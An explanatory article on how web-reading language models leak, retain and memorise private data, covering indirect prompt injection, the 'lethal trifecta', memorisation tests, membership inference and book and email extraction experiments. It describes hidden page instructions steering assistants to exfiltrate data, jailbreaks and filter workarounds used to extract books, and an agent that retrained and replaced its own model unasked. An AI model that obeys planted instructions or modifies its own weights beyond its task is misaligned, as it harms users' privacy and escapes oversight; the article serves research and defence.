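# Data leakage and retention in language models that read untrusted web content

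## How a web-reading model handles data, and where the data can go

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies have connected these models to search engines, browsers, mailboxes and file stores, so one assistant can read a public web page and a private letter in the same task. This creates several routes for data leakage, in which sensitive information reaches someone who should not have it. A hostile web page can get the assistant to send the information out. The company that runs the model, or a firm between that company and the user, can store it. A later model can be trained on it and reproduce it for a stranger.

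### Tokens, weights and the context window

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Training sets the model's weights, usually billions of other numbers that determine how strongly each part of the network affects the next. *Teaching AI to learn*, a magazine article from Transformer, equates learning in a model with changes to the weights only.

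After training, the model computes its answer one token at a time from its weights and the context window, which is the text it can see while answering. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any documents that software has added. Several current models have windows of one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels, or thousands of ordinary emails.

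Retrieval means fetching outside text and placing it in the model's context window, as a chatbot does when it searches the web. A tool is a function the model can call by writing a request in a set format, for instance to open a web address or search a mailbox. An agent is a language model that can use tools over several steps. The model only writes tokens, while ordinary software carries out each request and adds the result to the window. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the window as holding user prompts, past interaction, tool calls and tool results together. Any private text the agent has looked up is therefore usually still in the window when the agent writes its next request to the outside world.

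### Following one bank reference

Suppose a person has connected an assistant to their mailbox. One message, from their bank, contains a reference number that would help a fraudster impersonate them. The person asks the assistant to summarise a web page.

That task doesn't require the mail. The reference can still end up in the context window if the person asked about the bank's message earlier in the conversation, if the assistant's memory supplied it, or if text on the web page got the assistant to search the mailbox. In ordinary deployments, the inference provider (the company that runs the model on its servers) then has it in readable form. If the request went through a router, a service that passes requests on to one of many inference providers, the router's operator received it too.

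Tool requests can send data beyond the model's provider. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, states that information in a conversation may help form a web search, so a search company can receive part of the context even without an attack. A web address can also carry data, since the site's server receives anything appended to it. Many tools belong to third parties, and OpenAI warns developers that data sent to an outside tool server falls under that server's own retention policy. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that its assistant can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly".

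The provider also keeps records. OpenAI's developer documentation distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, from application state, which is data that some features need to store to work. Application state includes prompt caches, which hold encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation so that it doesn't have to process the same opening text twice. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, logs both the parameters of tool calls and the responses to them, so a mailbox search that returned the bank's message would put the message in a log. Staff with the right permissions, an intruder, or a litigant with a court order could read such records. Some business customers can obtain zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to store prompts and outputs after processing a request. Even under ZDR, certain OpenAI features may still store application state.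 How long each copy lasts varies by product and setting.

The assistant's long-term memory may hold another copy. This memory is a store of notes outside the model, and software adds relevant notes to later conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources, although some sources and workflows block new memories. Saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, and deleting the chat or disconnecting the mailbox does not necessarily delete them. The bank reference could therefore return to the context window months later, while the model is reading a different web page for an unrelated task.

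Human reviewers may also see the data. Google has people, including trained staff of its service providers, read a subset of chats. It detaches chats from the user's account before the service providers get them, but this does not appear to remove a name or a bank reference from the text itself. Sending feedback widens what reviewers may see. If a user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback, Google receives the last 24 hours of their chats, including content from connected apps.

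Whether the reference can enter a training set depends on the provider's terms and the user's settings. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from a connected Google account, but it makes exceptions for conversations that users submit as feedback, text that they paste in, and data included in ChatGPT's response. The assistant's sentence quoting the reference may therefore be used for training even though the bank's email is not, unless the user has switched off the model-improvement setting. For users who have agreed to training, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* similarly excludes raw content from connectors unless someone copies it into the conversation. Google trains models on saved activity when its "Keep Activity" setting is on, and turning that setting off disconnects Google Workspace, including the mailbox.

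The last place the data can go is the weights of a newly trained model. If the training run includes the reference, the model may encode it well enough to reproduce it, and anyone who can prompt the model might then be able to read it. Whether a text counts as memorised depends on the definition, which needs some care.

### Exfiltration, retention, memorisation

Discussions of AI and privacy often confuse three failures that can occur on this route. Exfiltration means sending private data to an attacker. It happens during the task, perhaps within seconds, regardless of the provider's storage policy. Retention means storing prompts, outputs or files after the request that needed them is finished. It requires no attacker, and it causes harm only if somebody later reads or misuses the copy. Memorisation means that a model's weights encode particular training texts, which requires training on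 data that somebody kept. Getting the model to output such a text is called extraction.

None of these remedies can replace another. A ZDR contract would not stop a hostile page from extracting the bank reference. Blocking the agent's outgoing requests does not change what the provider logs, and opting out of training prevents neither the theft nor the logging. But one failure can lead to another, since text that a provider retains may become training data, and a later hostile page could steal what is stored in memory.

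Reading a web page does not by itself change a model's weights. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), developers usually train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and only then deploy it. When ChatGPT recalls a name or reads an uploaded file, software has put text into the context, and the weights stay the same. Models also adapt to examples in a prompt, but *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) states that this happens "without any parameter updates".

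Some research systems do change their weights during use. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, covers methods that update parts of a model while it reads a long text. In controlled experiments for Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), a coding agent with access to its own model's weights and to training tools retrained and replaced that model without being told to. The researchers also showed that such training can embed recoverable information. Neither case resembles the commercial assistant in the example, which has no access to its own weights or to training tools. However, according to the Oxford piece, there is little transparency about how often companies update their models, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the vendor's claim that the weights are fixed.

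### Why a page can give orders

Exfiltration through a web page is possible because a model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that retrieval lets people other than the user write into the prompt, whereas early work on prompt attacks had assumed that the attacker was the user. They showed that text hidden from human visitors to a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. In this technique, which they called indirect prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in content that a model reads, and the model follows it as if its user had given it. They also foresaw that instructions in an email could make an assistant gather personal data and email it out.

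The user's request and the web page deserve different degrees of trust, but according to *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), they form a single token sequence and pass through the same layers of the model. Developers can wrap the page in markers meaning "this is only data", but the markers are part of the same sequence, and a page's author can forge them or write around them.

Prompt injection lacks the kind of fix that exists for SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that language models have no place for such a fix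 because they only ever predict the next token. He thinks programmers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, gave the argument a mathematical form. Imagine a classifier that sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must decide whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

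½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible classifier still errs once in a hundred cases. Zero error requires a TV of 1. At the input layer that is out of reach, because the token for "send" gets the same numbers whether the user typed it or the web page contains it. From this and two further steps the three authors conclude that nothing inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what untrusted text means, and never on how somebody has encoded it.

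The proof is weaker for the deeper parts of the network, where surrounding text has altered each representation, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. Their conclusion rules out a guarantee of stopping every attack, but a defence could still stop nearly all of them. The conclusion also doesn't apply to systems in which software outside the model decides which tool calls may go ahead.

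### Three conditions for theft

An instruction on a web page cannot steal data by itself. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The assistant in the example has all three. Its mailbox contains the bank reference, a stranger wrote the web page it reads, and its tool for fetching pages can send out the reference as part of a web address.

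The three conditions are easier to meet than they look. An assistant with access to a mailbox can meet them all without reading a web page, because the mailbox holds private messages, anyone can send it a message, and the assistant may be able to reply. Long-term memory also counts as private data. Willison described a demonstration in July 2026 in which a researcher extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memory through the links Claude followed. Loading an image is also enough to provide an external channel.

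Willison concludes that only removing one of the three conditions reliably prevents this kind of theft, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something works. The test covers only exfiltration, so an assistant that lacks one or more of the conditions may still leave the bank reference in a log or a training set.

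### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Definitions and proofs can establish what a term such as "memorised" means, and they can rule out a guarantee, as Pant and colleagues try to do. They don't measure how often data escapes, but controlled experiments can. Researchers who plant a secret know whether it came out, and they can find the cause by changing one thing at a time. The rate they measure applies only to the models and attacks they tested.

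Surveys of the web and disclosed flaws in products show that the danger exists outside the laboratory. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known injection phrasings and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions. The count is a minimum for the pages they searched, because the search would miss new phrasings, and it covers instructions rather than data thefts.

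Most evidence about retention comes from documents. Policies record what a company has promised, and court records can reveal what a judge has ordered it to keep or hand over, but neither shows directly what its servers do. An outsider can test a provider by sending it a canary credential, a fake key that alerts its owner if anyone uses it. An alert is strong evidence that the key escaped. The absence of an alert is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because a copy can be stored without being used. Auditors can examine systems closed to everyone else, within the scope and dates of their engagement. Remote attestation, a signed statement from hardware of which software it is running, lets outsiders check that software for themselves, but it can't show what happens to data after it leaves the machine.

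## What it means for a model to have memorised a text

If the bank reference did enter a training set, researchers could not search the model's weights for it, because training adjusts numbers and does not store texts as searchable records. They have to infer memorisation from the model's behaviour, either what it outputs or the probabilities it assigns. Their definitions differ on which behaviour counts, so the same model can look safe under one definition but not another.

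### Definitions based on extraction

The most common definition assumes that the tester already has the training text. The tester splits it into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether the output matches the suffix exactly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) calls a text that passes "discoverably extractable". Testers mostly use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so each text gets a single yes or no. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that models emit more memorised text when they are larger, when the training data contains more copies of the text, and when the prompt is longer. A text can therefore fail the test with a short prefix and pass with a long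 one.

A broader definition counts a text as memorised if an attacker can find any prompt that makes the model output it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) traces this definition to 2023 work by Nasr and colleagues. It is closer to a real theft, since a thief usually lacks the training data, but the attacker must then work out which outputs came from the training set. The definition is also very loose. Morris and colleagues point out that a model told to repeat "cat" a thousand times will do so whether or not it memorised such a text.

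Both definitions leave out chance. Many products sample each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. Hayes and colleagues therefore call a text (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent samples from its prefix will contain the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more. If a single sample succeeds with probability q, the condition is

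1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If the model completes the bank reference correctly in 1% of samples, the chance that 100 samples all miss is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, so the chance that at least one is correct is about 63%. To raise that to 99%, an attacker needs log(0.01) / log(0.99) samples, or 459 after rounding up. A tester can calculate the per-sample probability q with one query instead of repeated sampling, by multiplying the probabilities of the suffix's tokens, each given the correct tokens before it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in a text over several steps, by multiplying the tokens' probabilities, each taken at the step where the token appears.

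Greedy decoding can underestimate the risk that a model will reveal memorised text. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, it failed to reproduce a suffix because the correct token ranked second at one position, but sampling would have produced the whole suffix about once in six tries. Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk from an attacker who gets only a few tries. The number of tries matters because an attacker can often check guesses elsewhere, for instance by trying a card number.

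Exact matching also misses text that a model reproduces with only a few wrong tokens. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) count the tokens in an n-token suffix that were not the model's first choice. They call this number k, so exact memorisation means k = 0. They class about 90% of training sequences as partially memorised, and they recovered some ten-token suffixes with one or two wrong tokens by using a second model to correct the choices. The 90% figure may overstate memorisation, because a model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general patterns in the language.

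Surrounding text also affects whether a test counts a text as memorised, which matters for a model that reads web pages. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, placed a retrieved document before each of 50,000 prefixes and measured the suffix's probability with and without the document. Strongly memorised texts stayed extractable. Texts near the threshold often crossed it, and more fell below it than rose above it. A test on bare prefixes would therefore miss some texts that can be extracted only when the context window also contains other text.

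### Comparison with texts the model never saw

Producing a training text does not prove that the model memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* with a deliberately flawed test. They gave OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model with public training data, the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from that data and asked it to repeat each one. It reproduced 70.1% of them exactly, which a naive test would count as memorisation. But it also reproduced 70.6% of 3,000 openings from articles newer than its training data, because in both cases it was copying from its context window.

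A published method can also count a text as memorised when the model never saw it in training. The method searches for a prompt that makes the model output the text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B with a slightly relaxed version. A famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky counted as memorised, with a 14-token prompt for 17 tokens of text. So did a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained, with a 22-token prompt for 23 tokens of text.

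Their remedy is a matched comparison. The tester collects N control texts that the model cannot have seen but that resemble the candidate in source, format and length. Every text gets a score by the same procedure, for example the probability of its suffix. The tester then computes

p̂ = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

and claims memorisation only if p̂ is no greater than a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 1%, at most 49 controls may equal or beat the candidate. The reasoning is that an unseen candidate, picked in the same way as the controls, would have a random rank among the 5,001 scores, so it would land in the top 50 no more than 1% of the time. The repetition test now gives the right answer, because the controls score as high as the candidates and nothing stands out.

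Cooper and colleagues ran this comparison on OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 later ones. For ten-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which is the false-positive rate. About a quarter of the apparent extraction is therefore what the model achieves on text it never saw. For 50-token suffixes the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single later passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. A long exact match is rarer than a short one but much better evidence of memorisation.

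The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidates. If the controls are harder to predict for a reason other than memorisation, such as an unusual subject, the tester will find memorisation that isn't there. A control that quotes older material can raise the threshold for detection and hide real memorisation. A candidate that fails the test may still be in the weights, since another prompt might make the model produce it.

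A text can pass the test for memorisation without being a practical extraction risk. When Cooper and colleagues compared books with later books by the same authors, the probability threshold for memorisation fell as low as 10⁻²⁷ per sample. Even at a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker making a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe for a 95% chance of success. They therefore propose to call a text "extractably memorised" only if it clears the threshold from this comparison and a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce it. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book met the first condition, but only 12.3% met both within 100,000 queries.

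Like Cooper and colleagues, Morris and colleagues do not accept an output alone as proof of memorisation, but they had drawn a more sceptical conclusion. They trained small models on large, carefully deduplicated datasets and found that the models completed unseen texts almost as often as training texts. They attributed all the remaining extraction to generalisation, the use of patterns that hold beyond the training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that near-copies of the "unseen" texts may have been in the training data, and that a negative result from one procedure does not refute a positive result from another. Their 50-token Wikipedia result supports the second point.

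### Membership inference

Membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data, does not require the model to output the text. The simplest version uses the loss, a measure of how improbable the model finds a text x of n tokens:

loss(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁).

The tester declares x a member if its loss falls below some threshold τ. Plain English has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so stronger tests ask what the loss would have been otherwise. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), from Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, does so with reference models, extra models that the tester trains on different samples of data. Some of them have seen x and some have not, which lets the tester estimate

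Λ(x) = P(observed loss | trained with x) / P(observed loss | trained without x).

A high ratio points to membership.

Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion parameters to test LiRA at scale. Under ordinary training, with a single pass over the data, its AUC stayed below 0.7. For one model, two passes over half the data raised it from 0.620 to 0.744. The tests seem to be weak largely because developers train large models on each text only once, among a vast number of others, so it leaves a faint trace. Morris and colleagues reach a similar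 conclusion from a formula that they fitted to small models and checked on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. It predicts that a loss-based test on an average text does no better than guessing once training uses a hundred or more tokens per parameter, as it does for current models.

Some papers report much better results, but many of those compared old web pages with new ones, and a test can score well on that comparison by detecting the date. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. The best of its 18 tests reached an AUC of 0.68, and removing the matching changed some AUCs by as much as 0.42. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a model as it stood at a saved point in its training, using texts from just before and just after that point, so the two groups match by construction.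 *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned texts into multiple-choice questions and reports a higher average AUC of 0.873 on six older models, including GPT-3.5. A model can answer such a question because it learned the fact from another text, so the reliability of that figure depends on how closely the texts used in training match those that weren't.

A good AUC can mislead when members are rare, because even a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged) can then produce more false positives than true ones. Suppose a test flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members, and is applied to a million texts of which 1,000 were in the training data. It flags 100 members and 9,990 non-members, so 99% of the texts it flags are non-members. This percentage is the false discovery rate, and Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) design a test to limit it in *Membership Inference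 Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. Baidoo and Diboo (2026) also argue that AUC can mislead, in a position paper titled *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*. In the LiRA paper, Carlini and colleagues had already proposed judging tests by how many members they catch at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less, and found that most earlier tests did poorly by this measure.

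For a commercial model, an outsider cannot establish the false-positive rate at all, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Formally the rate is

FPR = P(test flags x | model trained without x),

and measuring it means training the same model again without x. The outsider has neither the training set nor the money. Testing other texts that the model never saw does not fill the gap, because the model might behave oddly on x in particular. Nor does an unpublished draft of x, since publishing x may have led other people to quote or discuss it in texts that the model did see. The owner of the bank reference could run a membership test and get a suspicious score, but could not say how often an innocent model would give the same one.

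### Training canaries and exposure

The problem disappears if somebody plants the text at random. A training canary is a unique made-up text placed in training data to measure whether the model memorises it. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, inserted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" into a small dataset and trained a model on it. They then compared the probability of that sentence with the probabilities of all the other nine-digit versions they might have inserted. If R is the set of possible versions and the canary's rank is its position when the most probable comes first, then

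exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank).

With a billion versions, a canary ranked first has an exposure of about 30, one ranked thousandth has about 20, and one ranked last has 0. The inserted number ranked first, and the model gave it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by one digit.

Exposure can reveal memorisation that never shows in ordinary use. In the same experiment, the model's most probable first digit was 0, but the canary began with 2, so greedy decoding from the opening words would have missed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also warns that a first-place rank does not guarantee recovery, and measures rank and recovery separately. Carlini and colleagues used canaries to check Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. A canary inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, meaning it was about a thousand times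 more likely than a typical alternative but still far from extractable.

Choosing a canary at random also gives the test a known false-positive rate, which an ordinary membership test lacks. Zhang and colleagues imagine a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model never trained on the number, its ranking of the billion possibilities doesn't depend on which one the site drew. The chance that the true number ranks in the top k is then at most k / |R|, where |R| is the number of possibilities, so it would rank in the top thousand by luck at most one time in a million. The test requires no retraining, but the owner has to plant the number before the developer collects the data, and needs access to the model's probabilities, which many services restrict. A bank reference could serve as an accidental canary if the bank drew it uniformly at random.

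### Storage capacity and rare records

Another way to approach memorisation is to ask how much a model can hold in total. Morris and colleagues define it as compression: a model has memorised a text to the extent that it shortens the text's description beyond what general knowledge allows. In practice they compare the trained model with a second model that stands in for general knowledge:

memorised bits = log₂ P_trained(x) − log₂ P_comparison(x),

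or zero if the comparison model does better. Take a ten-digit reference number to which the trained model gives a probability of 1% and the comparison model one in ten billion. It counts as about 27 memorised bits.

To find the limit, they generated data that a model could not generalise from. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so every token carried exactly 11 bits and no pattern could help predict it. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on increasingly large sets of these sequences. The total memorised rose with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. These figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might store more. An earlier study by other researchers had estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

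If the estimate holds for much larger models, one with 8 billion parameters can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues cite a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. It could store about one two-thousandth of that data, or 0.002 bits per token on average.

That average does not protect any particular record. Ten random digits carry about 33 bits, which about nine parameters could store, and a model need not spread its memory evenly. Morris and colleagues trained a 20-million-parameter model on more English text than it could store, with duplicates removed, and found that it memorised the texts with the rarest words most. Seventeen of the twenty most memorised texts contained passages in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token. *The Secret Sharer* describes a model with some 600,000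 parameters, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one added sentence containing a social security number. The model was much smaller than its training data, but it completed the number when given the first few digits. A limit that holds for every record has to come from the training method. Differential privacy, for example, bounds how much any one record can change the model.

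## Experiments that extract training data

Since 2021, researchers have also extracted text from models that companies had already released. Nobody had planted this text in the training data. The most striking results concern famous books, but the results on email addresses and phone numbers are more relevant to what might happen to a bank reference.

### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In 2021 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted hundreds of verbatim training passages from OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses that appeared in only one training document, although one document can hold many copies of the same string. Carlini and colleagues later found that the share of training text they could extract rose roughly log-linearly with model size, repetition and prompt length. Each doubling of a model's size, or of the number of copies of a text, added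 about the same amount to that share.

The usual test, which gives a model the first half of a training passage and checks whether it supplies the second, is harder to run on chatbots. Their developers train them to answer a user rather than continue a text, so they tend not to complete the passage even if their weights encode it. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that an odd, repetitive request could make ChatGPT stop behaving this way and output training text. Because OpenAI does not publish its training data, they compared the output with a large collection of web text and counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

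The version of that work published at the ICLR conference in 2025 added fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Cooper (2026), a member of the team, describes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* how they fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's service for developers. The fine-tuned model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. The public does not use this fine-tuned model, but the experiment showed that the text was still in the weights.

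### Books from four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether an outsider could extract whole books from commercial models. In August and September 2025, they tried Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. They chose thirteen books, mostly ones that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had heavily memorised according to earlier tests. As a control, they added a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training cutoffs.

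In the first phase, the researchers gave the model a few words from the opening of the book and asked it to continue. An attempt succeeded if the longest run of correct words covered at least 60% of a short target passage. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a jailbreak on them, a prompt designed to get round safety training. Software randomly scrambled the request, for instance by swapping letters, until a variant worked or 10,000 had been tried. In the second phase, the researchers repeatedly asked the model to continue, without giving it any more of the book, until it refused, signalled the end or reached the query limit.

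They scored the output by near-verbatim recall. A model reciting a long book drops or changes a word here and there, so demanding an exact copy would be too strict, but counting every short match would give credit for common phrases. The software therefore finds runs of words that match the book in the same order, joins runs separated by no more than two words, and discards anything shorter than 20 words. It then joins the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything shorter than 100. The score is

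near-verbatim recall = matching words in the remaining passages / words in the book.

The words in the gaps do not count, and the method can miss passages that the model output in the wrong order, so the score is likely to be too low. The 100-word minimum is also well above the 50 tokens, or about 38 words, that researchers usually accept as evidence of extraction.

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the reported run for each model gave these results:

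| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | none | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | none | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude also output at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other combinations of model and book gave 10% or less, but a low percentage can still be a lot of text. GPT-4.1's 4% of *Harry Potter* is about 3,200 words, and Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700. All four models failed in the first phase with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, and with the control.

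GPT-4.1 scored low partly because it refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more when they started afresh at each chapter and retried refused requests, which could succeed later. Some runs also hit filters meant to block copyrighted text, but changing settings such as the length of each answer often avoided them. The researchers warn against using the scores to rank the models because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly reported the most successful run.

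Newer models have since replaced all four. Anthropic had removed the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series from its chat interface by the end of November 2025, but in December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The scores are weak evidence about the successors, whose training data and safeguards may differ. A later experiment on commercial models, reported in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, has the same limitation because it used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, which newer models have also replaced.

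### What fine-tuning can bring back

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models, including GPT-4o, to expand plot summaries into full passages, then gave them summaries of books left out of the fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. Afterwards, the longest verbatim passages exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led the models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors, and Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories led them to reproduce almost no long passages. The fine-tuning data did not contain the books, so the long passages must have come from earlier training.

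Liu and colleagues also report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book, but Cooper argues that this figure is invalid. It includes every run of five or more words that matches any part of the book, across 100 outputs for each excerpt. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 outputs, about a hundred times the length of the book, and five ordinary words can easily match by chance. The summaries may also put the book's wording in the prompt, even though the software removes five-word overlaps before counting. Cooper says the paper has no negative controls, but at least one version of the paper describes two, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with outputs about them. These controls measure chance matches but would not detect wording that leaked through a summary of the test book.

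The paper's breakdown largely supports Cooper. In the tests across authors, matches covered 48.5% of a book on average. Runs of five to nine words made up 77% of that coverage, and runs of 50 words or more made up only 5.6%, which is roughly 3% of an average book. The share was much higher for some books. GPT-4o, for example, reproduced 68.9% of the children's novel *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. Fine-tuning can evidently recover much of a few famous books, but the experiment does not show that models hold most of a typical book.

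Personal data can become recoverable again in the same way. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used names and email addresses from Enron, the American energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed. They took six models of up to 4 billion parameters that had learned these name-address pairs and trained them on unrelated text until direct questions recovered fewer addresses. They then had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on its highest-probability guesses. Recovery of 100 target addresses rose by 6 to 21 percentage points, although the researchers had supplied no real addresses.

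The result is convincing because the experiment had a matched control. The same fine-tuning raised recovery from 42% to 63% in a model that had once seen the addresses, but produced no gain in a model that had not. A failed extraction attempt is therefore poor evidence that a model has forgotten something. The attack requires the ability to fine-tune the model and read its probabilities, which an ordinary chatbot user lacks. It also worked much less well when the researchers paired names with random strings, and a bank reference is more like a random string than an email address.

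### Email addresses and phone numbers

Several research groups have looked for personal data in models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that lets researchers check what the models were trained on. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, estimate that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses. They checked 1,750 automatically detected items by hand and kept 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They then gave models from the Pythia family up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each item.

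The largest model Subramani and colleagues tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The largest model reproduced nearly 20% of the email addresses but only 3–5% of the phone numbers. Some of the addresses may be guesses, because the text before an address often contains its owner's name. Models reproduced area codes about five times as often as full phone numbers, so even a failed completion can reveal roughly where someone lives.

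A real attacker would rarely have the exact text that came before a secret, so Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, tried prompts that contained no training text. They sent GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, 5,000 email headers with every field left blank. Averaged over three runs, the replies contained 374 different real addresses from the Enron mail in the model's training data. Prompts made of the opening words of real training emails extracted 413, so knowing the text helped little. It helped more with phone numbers, where real openings extracted 180 and blank headers extracted 76.

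For these counts, Makhlouf and colleagues distinguished verified addresses from strings that only looked like addresses. A model asked to continue a sentence about emailing someone will nearly always write something in the format of an address, whether or not the address exists. The researchers counted an address as verified only if it was one of 86,689 that appeared both in the original Enron mail and in the version inside the Pile. GPT-J wrote 4,963 different address-like strings in response to the blank headers, and 7.5% of them were verified. With prompts about contacting someone, the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B wrote 1,632 such strings per run, of which 27 were verified, so counting by format alone would have overstated that leak sixtyfold.

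Verifying that a generated address is real doesn't prove that the model memorised it. Many Enron addresses follow the pattern first.last@enron.com, so a model can produce a real one by combining two common names. The person's address is exposed either way, but a model couldn't guess a random reference number by following a pattern. The verified count can also be too low, because it leaves out real addresses from other parts of the Pile.

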